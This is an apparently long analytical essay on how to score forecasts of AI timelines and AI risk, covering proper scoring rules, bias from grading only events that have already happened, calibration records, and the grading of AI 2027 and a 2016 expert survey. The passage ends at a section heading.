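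If the milestone then arrives in 2028, the grader uses the probability that each forecaster gave to that year. A scores ln 0.15 = −1.90 and B scores ln 0.05 = −3.00. A's probability was three times B's, so A wins by three to one, although B was ahead by two to one at the end of 2027. If A had given 2028 just 1% and moved the other 14 percentage points to later years, B would have won by five to one, even though A's forecast for 2026 was the same.

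The grader can get the same scores by splitting each forecast into yearly questions about whether the milestone will arrive that year if it has not arrived already. A's answers are 30% for 2026, 36% for 2027 (25/70) and 33% for 2028 (15/45). The outcomes are no, no and yes, so A's log scores are −0.357, −0.442 and −1.099, for a total of −1.90. The sum is proper because each question is a yes-or-no question and a forecaster's answer does not affect whether the next one is asked.

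The grader has to add the yearly scores rather than average them, because averaging would give the first year's forecast extra weight whenever the milestone came early. Good Judgment Open's daily averages have the same effect.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier penalties on cumulative questions, which ask whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2026, by the end of 2027, and so on for every threshold. The threshold-weighted version counts only thresholds up to the grading date. With one threshold per year, if the grading date is the end of 2026 and the milestone has not arrived, A's penalty is 0.30², or 0.09, and B's is 0.0025. If the grading date is the end of 2028 and the milestone arrives that year, A's total is 0.48 and B's is 0.74. A forecaster certain of 2027 would get a penalty of 1 for being a year off, whereas their log score would be minus infinity.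 The grader can also give some dates more weight than others, for instance if a policy decision depends on the next three years.

Taggart and colleagues prove that these scores stay proper. Before scoring, the grader adds up the probability that a forecaster gave to all dates after the grading date and treats the total as a single outcome, "not yet". The grader then always knows which outcome occurred, so any strictly proper rule can be used. Forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe about every date up to the grading date. How they divide the remaining probability among later dates doesn't affect their score. The method also works for forecasters who think the event may never happen, because the probability of "never" goes into the same total.

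### Why grading only past events favors early dates

Scoring only the events that have already happened can favor a forecaster who expects them too early. Taggart and colleagues show this with a simulation of 10,000 products, each with a lifetime made up of three random periods that average three, two and one months. One forecaster knew how long the first two periods would last and had the right distribution for the third. Another had the same information but thought the third period would be half as long, on average, as it really was. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who expected failures too early got a penalty of 0.237, and the accurate one got 0.315. With the threshold-weighted CRPS over all the products and a grading date of six months, the accurate forecaster had the lower penalty, 0.232 compared with 0.275.

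Lists of AI milestones that arrived ahead of schedule have the same bias, since milestones that are running late are not on them yet. Predictions of what AI will not do by some deadline have it too, because they can fail early but can't succeed until the deadline passes. In August, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded ten predictions for the end of that year. One, made with 80% confidence, was that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. It had already failed, because Anthropic's Fable model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. This kind of selection may explain part of the pattern of misses that Todd describes, but it can't explain the misses on quantities forecast for a fixed date, such as company revenue.

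Survival-CRPS, a score from research on predicting how long patients will live, has a subtler error. If the event happens before the grading date, the score penalizes the forecast over the whole timeline. Otherwise, it penalizes the forecast only up to the grading date. The score therefore penalizes probability on distant dates only if the event comes early, which gives forecasters a reason to shift probability toward early dates. In the product simulation, with a grading date of two months, the forecaster who expected failures too early won again.

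Even a proper score can rank two flawed forecasters differently at different grading dates. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures much too late scored better than a less informed but unbiased one when graded at six months, but worse at twelve. A ranking made in 2030 would likewise be weak evidence of who is more useful for decisions that depend on the 2040s.

A grader can still tell forecasters apart when there are many cases. The Australian researchers compared two flood forecasting systems over 665 occasions, most of them without a flood, and one was better by 3.3 to 3.7 hours on the threshold-weighted CRPS (p = 0.031). An AI timeline usually concerns one event, so the grader has only one case.

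The proofs also assume that the grading date is independent of the event. AI forecasts may break this assumption. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, announced in August 2026 that its timelines assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, nobody can grade those forecasts after that point, and the slowdown may well happen because AI was advancing quickly.

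### Medians can be scored and averages cannot

Many people publish a single date. If it is a median, the grader can still use a proper scoring rule: replace any forecast or outcome date after the grading date with the grading date, then set the penalty to half the distance between the forecast and the outcome. For AI timelines, this rule often can't distinguish between forecasts. In the LEAP survey from spring 2026, the median dates for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. With any grading date before 2047, both forecasts get the same score whatever happens. If AGI arrived in 2035 and someone graded the forecasts in 2040, each would get a penalty of 2.5 years.

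Average dates are worse to ask for than medians. Suppose two forecasters both spread 80% of their probability evenly over the years 2026 to 2035. One puts the other 20% on 2036 and the other puts it on 2045, so their average dates are about 2031.6 and 2033.4. They give the same probability to every year through 2035, so nothing that happens by then can favor one over the other, and no score calculated at the end of 2035 can reward both for reporting their own averages. Taggart and colleagues prove that this failure is general. Timeline surveys should therefore ask for medians and other percentiles, or better still for the probability of arrival by each of several dates.

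### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

The best-known attempt to grade an AI timeline used none of these scores. *AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast the real world was moving compared with the story. They gave each measurable prediction a multiplier, where 1 means the real world is keeping up with the story and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. They then used the average multiplier to adjust the dates in the rest of the story. At 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

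The result depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was growing roughly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these predictions deserved less influence, so they averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. They explained their choice, which is reasonable, but they made it after the results were in.

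An average pace can also hide large errors in opposite directions. AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the original forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

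By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, with a central estimate of about 75%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise may reflect changes to their list of indicators. They had dropped predictions they considered out of date, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which contained the SWE-bench miss. The worst miss among the remaining predictions was on public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They also judged much of the story's account of mid-2026 a miss, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects.

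Two people could write the same story, one certain of it and the other giving it a one-in-five chance, and get the same pace, so a pace is not a proper score. A pace below 1 also does not show that the writers were wrong. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which implies about a four-in-five chance that the real world turns out slower.

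The same group also publishes probability distributions, which a grader can score. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. From this, the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Three months earlier, the group had judged the real world to be behind overall. In August, the most aggressive of the group's distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. That forecast has a log score of −3.2 or worse, and a forecaster who had said 20% would have given the outcome at least five times the probability. The outcome is uncertain,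 since METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group also singled out this quantity because it had surprised them, so it is not a fair sample of their forecasts.

### Scoring the 2016 expert survey

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

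In February 2023, a grader checked the researchers' median answers against events and judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' answers. To calculate the Brier score, the grader rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downward. Six of the 24 tasks rounded to 10% had happened, including writing good Python code and transcribing speech. Three of the seven 50% forecasts had happened, and so had the only 90% forecast, winning at poker. The average Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. The six tasks in the 10% group that had happened account for about 70% of the total penalty. Some of that penalty is due to the rounding. The researchers had given writing good Python code a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so the forecast for 2023 should have been well above 10%.

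The grader also tested altered versions of the forecasts. Multiplying the time until every forecast date by 1.5 gave a score of 0.26, dividing it by 1.5 gave 0.29, and shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31. The researchers therefore seem to have had some idea of both the overall speed and the order of events, though 32 related tasks are weak evidence.

Several verdicts were open to dispute. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players at StarCraft II but not the champions. The grader first counted this as a success, then changed the verdict after a reader objected. The same reader argued that AI could already explain its moves in a game, and the grader agreed. These two changes moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. A member of AI Impacts objected to counting a sorting task as achieved, because the survey had specified a particular kind of system. The researchers gave a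 90% chance that AI could win at Angry Birds within six years, but laboratories had apparently never seriously tried. The grader marked it as a failure, although the question was about what laboratories could do if they tried.

The grader marked the essay task as not achieved, but soon afterward accepted that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, released just after the cutoff, could do it. Changing that one verdict would have raised the score from 0.21 to 0.24, nearly as bad as forecasting 50% every time.

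Many more of the forecasts have come due since then. The median researcher had put 28 of the 32 tasks at 50% or more within ten years, by 2026, and nine of those at 90% or more. Four of the nine were on the 2023 list of achievements. The other five were working as a telephone banking operator, playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. If the 90% forecasts were well calibrated, about four of these five should now be feasible. The survey also asked for the probability of each task within ten years, and a grader can now score those answers without rounding.

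The researchers' forecasts about mathematics look too cautious. They gave AI a 10% chance by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066, of choosing and proving theorems worthy of top journals. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 meets the harder-sounding part, proving the theorem, although people had posed the problem. An AI that can do this could very likely also win the Putnam competition for undergraduates, which the median researcher gave only a 10% chance of happening by 2031.

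### How much the milestone's definition matters

Forecast dates depend heavily on the milestone. In the same LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, twenty years before the same panel's date for AGI. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Graders will probably be able to score the software forecasts within a few years, but a forecaster could be right about software and badly wrong about AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

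The wording of the question also affects the forecast, even when the milestone stays the same. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked for the year by which human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing put it 40 years away, while those asked for its probability within 40 years said 30%. If it has not arrived by 2056, the first answer will get a log score of −0.69 and the second −0.36, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. That ratio comes from wording alone, and it is slightly larger than the one between A and B at the end of 2026. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation.

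Repeated surveys are useful only if the question stays fixed. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is on a par with electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by one level or less. Because the question and the people were the same, these shifts are changes of opinion. Graders will have to wait until 2040 to score the two waves separately and see whether the later one was better.

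The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts about every quarter, and its milestones have varied. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update focused on a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary as well. In August, Kokotajlo had given this stronger milestone a 50% chance before 2029, and by November everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive during 2027. A grader should score each forecast from the day it was made and compare forecasters only over the same period, because someone forecasting in November knows more than someone forecasting in April.

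The group's November forecasts also include a milestone closer to LEAP's AGI, AI that can automate all white-collar work. Its members gave this a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance by 2039. The definitions differ, and the group's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. If both forecasts were about the same event, whether it had happened by the end of 2027 would provide some evidence about which was better. If it had not happened, the expert's probability for that outcome would be 1.6 to 2 times that of a forecaster who had said 50%. If it had happened, that forecaster's probability would be at least 2.5 times the expert's, and far more if the expert had put most of the 20% in the 2030s.

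## Calibration records and the problem of rare events

If a forecaster has answered hundreds of questions, a grader can check whether their probabilities were right, as well as whether they beat other forecasters. The grader groups the forecasts by stated probability, for example putting everything near 20% together, and counts how often the events in each group happened. The forecaster is calibrated if about 20% of the events in the 20% group happened, about 70% in the 70% group, and so on.

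### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how calibration fits into the Brier score by splitting the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The table shows this split for an invented forecaster who answered 100 questions using only three probabilities. Forty of the 100 events happened, so the base rate (the overall frequency) is 40%.

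| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 (20%) | 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.005 | 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.020 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 (40%) | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 (90%) | 0 | 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.050 |
| All | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0.005 | 0.070 |

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by the group's share of the questions. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution (unrelated to questions resolving) is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, weighted the same way. Higher is better, because it means the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and depends only on the questions.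 The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.005 − 0.070 + 0.240 = 0.175. Averaging the 100 squared errors gives the same number.

Someone who said 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. Their reliability and resolution would both be zero, so their Brier score would be 0.24, much worse than 0.175. Their forecasts also wouldn't have helped anyone decide which of the 100 events to prepare for. A reader who noticed that the forecaster in the table was miscalibrated could treat each 10% as 20% and get a score of 0.170, but no such correction could improve the constant forecast of 40%.

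Splitting the Brier score into reliability and its other components misleads when there are few questions. Calibration Ledger's *Track record*, a public log of one person's forecasts, reports this split once ten questions have resolved. The split groups forecasts by probability, so if those ten forecasts all had different probabilities, each group would contain one event, with a frequency of either 0 or 100%. Reliability would then equal the whole Brier score, and even an excellent forecaster would look badly calibrated. Wider groups reduce this problem, but they can hide errors by mixing forecasts of 12% with forecasts of 28%.

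Comparing one forecaster's calibration error with another's Brier score also makes no sense. *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) treats each measure as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against the forecasts. For the Brier score, the gambler knows how every event turned out, while for calibration error the gambler knows only the average outcome in each group of forecasts. The gamblers also face different limits on their bets, so their winnings are on different scales.

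### Counting questions too early

The bias toward early dates that Taggart and colleagues found also distorts calibration records, because a forecast question resolves yes as soon as the event happens but resolves no only at its deadline. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. At every check before the last deadline, the events in the record had happened more often than the forecaster had predicted.

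The same thing happens in real data. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions in August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines that had not yet passed, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for forecasts of the same probability, which would make forecasts that were too high look better than they were. The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, as Metaculus does in its public track record.

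Grading long-range forecasts can mean waiting decades. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area that the Survey had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. To judge whether the forecasts were too low, a grader has to wait until 2038, when the areas that had no large earthquake can be counted too. As Lehmann points out, a probability for each year would have let people grade the forecasts as they went along. The same applies to forecasts of AI catastrophe "by 2100".

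### What the AI records show

In 2023 Metaculus analyzed its own record on AI. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result toward 0 or 100%, scored 0.182. On 88 questions about quantities, the crowd's continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range.

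A critic had called the crowd's performance on AI close to chance, based on a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied that a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by luck. This is a fair reply to the claim that the crowd was guessing, but it doesn't show that the crowd was calibrated. When 64 questions are sorted into ten groups, each group has about six, and in a group with forecasts near 50%, the share of events that happen could easily differ from the forecast by 20 percentage points by chance.

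Comparing with 50% is also lenient. In the smaller set, about 36.5% of the events happened, so someone who always said 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd, but nobody knew that frequency in advance. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* uses a fairer baseline. For each question, it predicts (y + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier resolved questions in related categories and y is the number of those that resolved yes. Metaculus easily beat this baseline across all subjects.

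The record provides little evidence about long-range forecasts. As of 2023, only eight of the site's yes-or-no questions, across all subjects, could be scored on forecasts made five years before they resolved. The crowd's average Brier score on them was 0.278, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, though the weighted forecast scored 0.182. In the site's main AI category, only one question could be scored on forecasts made three years ahead.

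A pooled record can also look good because errors cancel. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 69 resolved questions about quantities from an AI tournament on Metaculus. If such forecasts are calibrated, the actual result should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution a tenth of the time. Together, the 69 forecasts passed this test, but the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Someone who relied on the pooled record would have trusted the benchmark forecasts too much.

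Newer evidence on benchmarks points the same way, but more weakly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades a survey of 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. If medians are calibrated, about half of the results should turn out higher. Scores on four of the five benchmarks exceeded the median forecast, as did the combined revenue of three AI companies, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. The score on the fifth benchmark, which tests coding, and the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem did not. If each result independently had a 50% chance of exceeding the median, at least five of the seven would do so 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

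Some records can't show calibration because the forecasters never gave probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be close to perfect calibration if each prediction meant 50%, but badly overconfident if each meant 90%. The report says that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, so the hit rate may be impressive, but nobody can measure how much so without probabilities.

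The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, publishes a reason for each verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Those matter more than they used to, because five of the ten predictions from 2025 were partial and only two were hits. One of the five, that opposition to data centers would sway some of the 2026 midterm elections, was graded before the elections took place. The report attributes many of its misses to timing. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was wrong at the time but soon came true. If it had given a probability for each year, it could have earned partial credit by a fixed rule.

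### How little a quiet record proves

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events. Accuracy on such events is hard to check because they are rare. Suppose two people gave the XPT medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, to each of many independent disasters. Each disaster that doesn't happen favors the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.027. The ratio reaches 20, roughly the strength of evidence scientists conventionally ask for, after 113 disasters in a row have not happened.

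One disaster would favor the higher forecast by a factor of 7.9, which cancels the evidence from about 78 questions where no disaster happened. Even if 0.38% is right, there is a 35% chance that at least one of the 113 disasters will happen. Allowing for this possibility, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 for the correct forecast after about 160 questions on average if 0.38% is right, and after about 83 if 3% is right.

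Extinction by 2100 is just one of these questions. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should favor the lower one by 50.7 to 49.3. Adding questions about pandemics, wars and earthquakes would mostly test whether the forecasters understand those events.

Checking one forecaster's calibration is harder still. By the usual 95% standard, it takes 99 forecasts in a row where the event doesn't happen to show that a 3% probability is too high, and 787 to show that 0.38% is too high.

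### Why grading only disasters rewards alarmists

Quiet results carry so little evidence that people are tempted to skip them and ask only who predicted the disasters that happened. Journalists often do this, and courts have too. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

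Suppose 100 possible disasters each have a 3% chance of happening, and three happen. An honest forecaster gave each one 3%, and an alarmist gave each one 50%. On the three that happened, the honest forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.94 and the alarmist's is 0.25. On all 100 questions, the honest forecaster's average is 0.03 and the alarmist's is still 0.25. If people remember only the disasters, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that false alarms then carry no penalty, because nobody grades them.

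Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a deliberately bad forecast look better than a perfect one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly luck, with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster knew everything predictable about each outcome. The "extremist" had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every forecast. Across all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by only 1.16. Much of what makes the highest outcomes so high is luck, which even a perfect forecast can't include. When luck plays only a small role, the perfect forecast is more accurate on the extremes too, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to predict.

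Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because selecting questions by their outcome makes any of them improper. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist also won on the log score and the continuous ranked probability score. The threshold-weighted version of the second score, which the last section used to ignore dates after the grading date, solves the problem if it counts only high thresholds but includes every outcome. With that version, the perfect forecast got a penalty of 0.018 and the extremist got 0.575.

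A grader can safely select questions by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they can look only at events that someone gave more than a 10% chance, because the forecaster chose that number before anyone knew what would happen. Calibration checks also select by forecast when they group predictions by stated probability. Lerch and colleagues also found that special scores for extreme events generally did no better than the ordinary log score at telling a right forecast from a wrong one. For AI risk, that suggests using the log score on every question, including those where nothing happened.

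### Scoring counts of incidents

Smaller harms happen more often, so a grader can score forecasts of how many there will be. If incidents occur independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the probability of exactly k in a year is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. The log score uses the probability for the actual count. Here are the probabilities from a forecaster who expects two serious incidents a year and another who expects six:

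| Actual count | Forecast of 2 | Forecast of 6 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 55 in favor of 2 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 4.5% | 6.1 in favor of 2 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 13.4% | 1.5 in favor of 6 |
| 6 | 1.2% | 16.1% | 13 in favor of 6 |

A single year's count of incidents can give strong evidence. If the question had been only whether any incident would occur, a yes would have favored the forecast of six by a factor of only 1.15, whether there was one incident or twenty.

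The same formula can turn some yes-or-no forecasts into rates. On LEAP's question about a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by the end of 2050, the experts' 62% implies about one expected event and the public's 35% about 0.4, if the rate is steady. Five quiet years would then favor the public's forecast by a factor of only 1.12. But the rate is unlikely to be steady. Someone who expects most of the danger to come in the 2040s could forecast 62% and still score almost as well as the public if no such event happens by 2031.

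The formula also assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely, but a single faulty model could cause dozens. Forecasters unsure of the rate should spread their probability more widely. Someone who thinks rates of two and six are equally likely should average the two columns of the table, which gives a 6.9% chance of a year with no incidents. A Poisson forecast with a rate of four gives only a 1.8% chance.

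Incident databases raise a different problem because they record only the incidents that someone noticed and reported. Suppose six serious incidents happen every year but only half get into the database. In a typical year the count is three, which favors a forecast of two over a forecast of six by a factor of 2. After five such years the factor is 34, even though the forecast of six was correct. Growing press interest in AI could cause the opposite error by raising the count while the harm stays the same. Defining a forecasting question by what a named database will list makes the answer clear, but forecasters then have to predict the reporting as well as the incidents.

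A set of resolved forecasts in the 2025 survey has a similar weakness, though it concerns danger levels rather than incidents. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. If the forecasts were calibrated and independent, all three ratings would rise 12% of the time. The median forecast for a fourth rating, persuasion, was 40%, but nobody could score it because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. Epoch AI reports that some forecasters had expected the company to avoid admitting to higher risk, which would have been a forecast about what OpenAI would report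 rather than how dangerous its models were.

### Percentages and odds

The way an organizer asks about a rare event can change the answer more than any score could detect. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers.

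One explanation is that percentages make people think of numbers from 1 to 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another commenter suspected the examples shown with the question, since a list of very unlikely events may lower answers in either format. To separate the two effects, that commenter proposed giving one group percentages with rare examples and another group odds with common examples. Whichever explanation is right, many people seem to mean "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

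The employee thought the format probably mattered less to the XPT's participants, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. The first commenter pointed out that the effect could be far smaller and still be huge. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert differed by about a factor of eight, which is less than one order of magnitude. Organizers could check for the effect by asking some participants in each format. A scoring rule would not help much, since a single case in which the event doesn't happen favors a forecast of 3 in 100 million over a forecast of 3% by a factor of only 1.03.

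### Whether to state a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government needs to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and that a probability alone is not enough. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because physics connects them to the many small ones that have already hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Without data or a theory, Narayanan and Kapoor say, the number is a guess, and the only reason to believe it is the forecaster's track record.

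Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster is accurate about rare events. In one example, a forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that they never go below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. A forecaster could therefore overstate tiny risks a thousandfold without their scores revealing it.

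These figures are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so one of them may get easier ones. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%, and the other 99,000 provide no information about the difference, so an organizer could ask only about the rare events. But even 1,000 questions is far more than anyone can collect on AI catastrophes, so the conclusion still holds for a dispute between 1% and one in a million. The gap between 3% and 0.38% is much easier to settle, but it would still take over a hundred independent questions.

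Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. In the XPT, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They add that the log score penalizes a forecast that is too low much more than one that is too high, so unsure forecasters should choose a number near the top of their range.

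This last argument is weaker. Under a proper score, the best report is the average of the probabilities that a forecaster considers possible. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% should report about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value, 0.1%, may be closer to what people mean by their belief. But the average is the right number for deciding how much to spend on a precaution, because it determines the expected harm.

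Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, but they object that estimates of AI extinction risk have no evidence behind them. They support forecasting AI milestones, and they want governments to choose policies that would help even if the extinction risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Low estimates have the same problem, since a record too short to show that 1% is too high is also too short to confirm one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a political view that no scoring method can test.

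*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes adding two numbers, "Belief" and "Plausibility", to risk estimates. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. One side is known to have a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6. The evidence rules out only the two blank sides, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

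Lohn writes each assessment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. A forecast of 25% could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0 from someone who thinks they know everything relevant, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 from someone who knows almost nothing. Lohn converts both to 25% by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out. If the second person instead split their ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, their forecast would be about 50%.

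The method also gives very different answers when an analyst combines experts, depending on how much of each assessment is ignorance. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that these numbers are no easier to get right than probabilities.

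These extra numbers are harder to score. A grader who converts the two versions of 25% back into probabilities has to give them the same score whatever happens, so the forecasters gain nothing by reporting their ignorance honestly. Lohn wants to communicate risk more clearly, not measure it more accurately, and the extra numbers can do that without being scored. Two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 might have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is. Lohn still wants policymakers to ask experts for a probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

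## What resolved tournament questions show about long-run forecasts

Nobody can grade a forecast about 2100 yet, so people who need one often choose a forecaster by their record on questions that have already resolved. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares experts' and superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk and concludes that the superforecasters' lower numbers are more likely to be right, partly because of the two groups' track records, though the evidence on those is scant. The track-record argument holds only if skill on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the XPT partly to test this.

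### How the XPT worked

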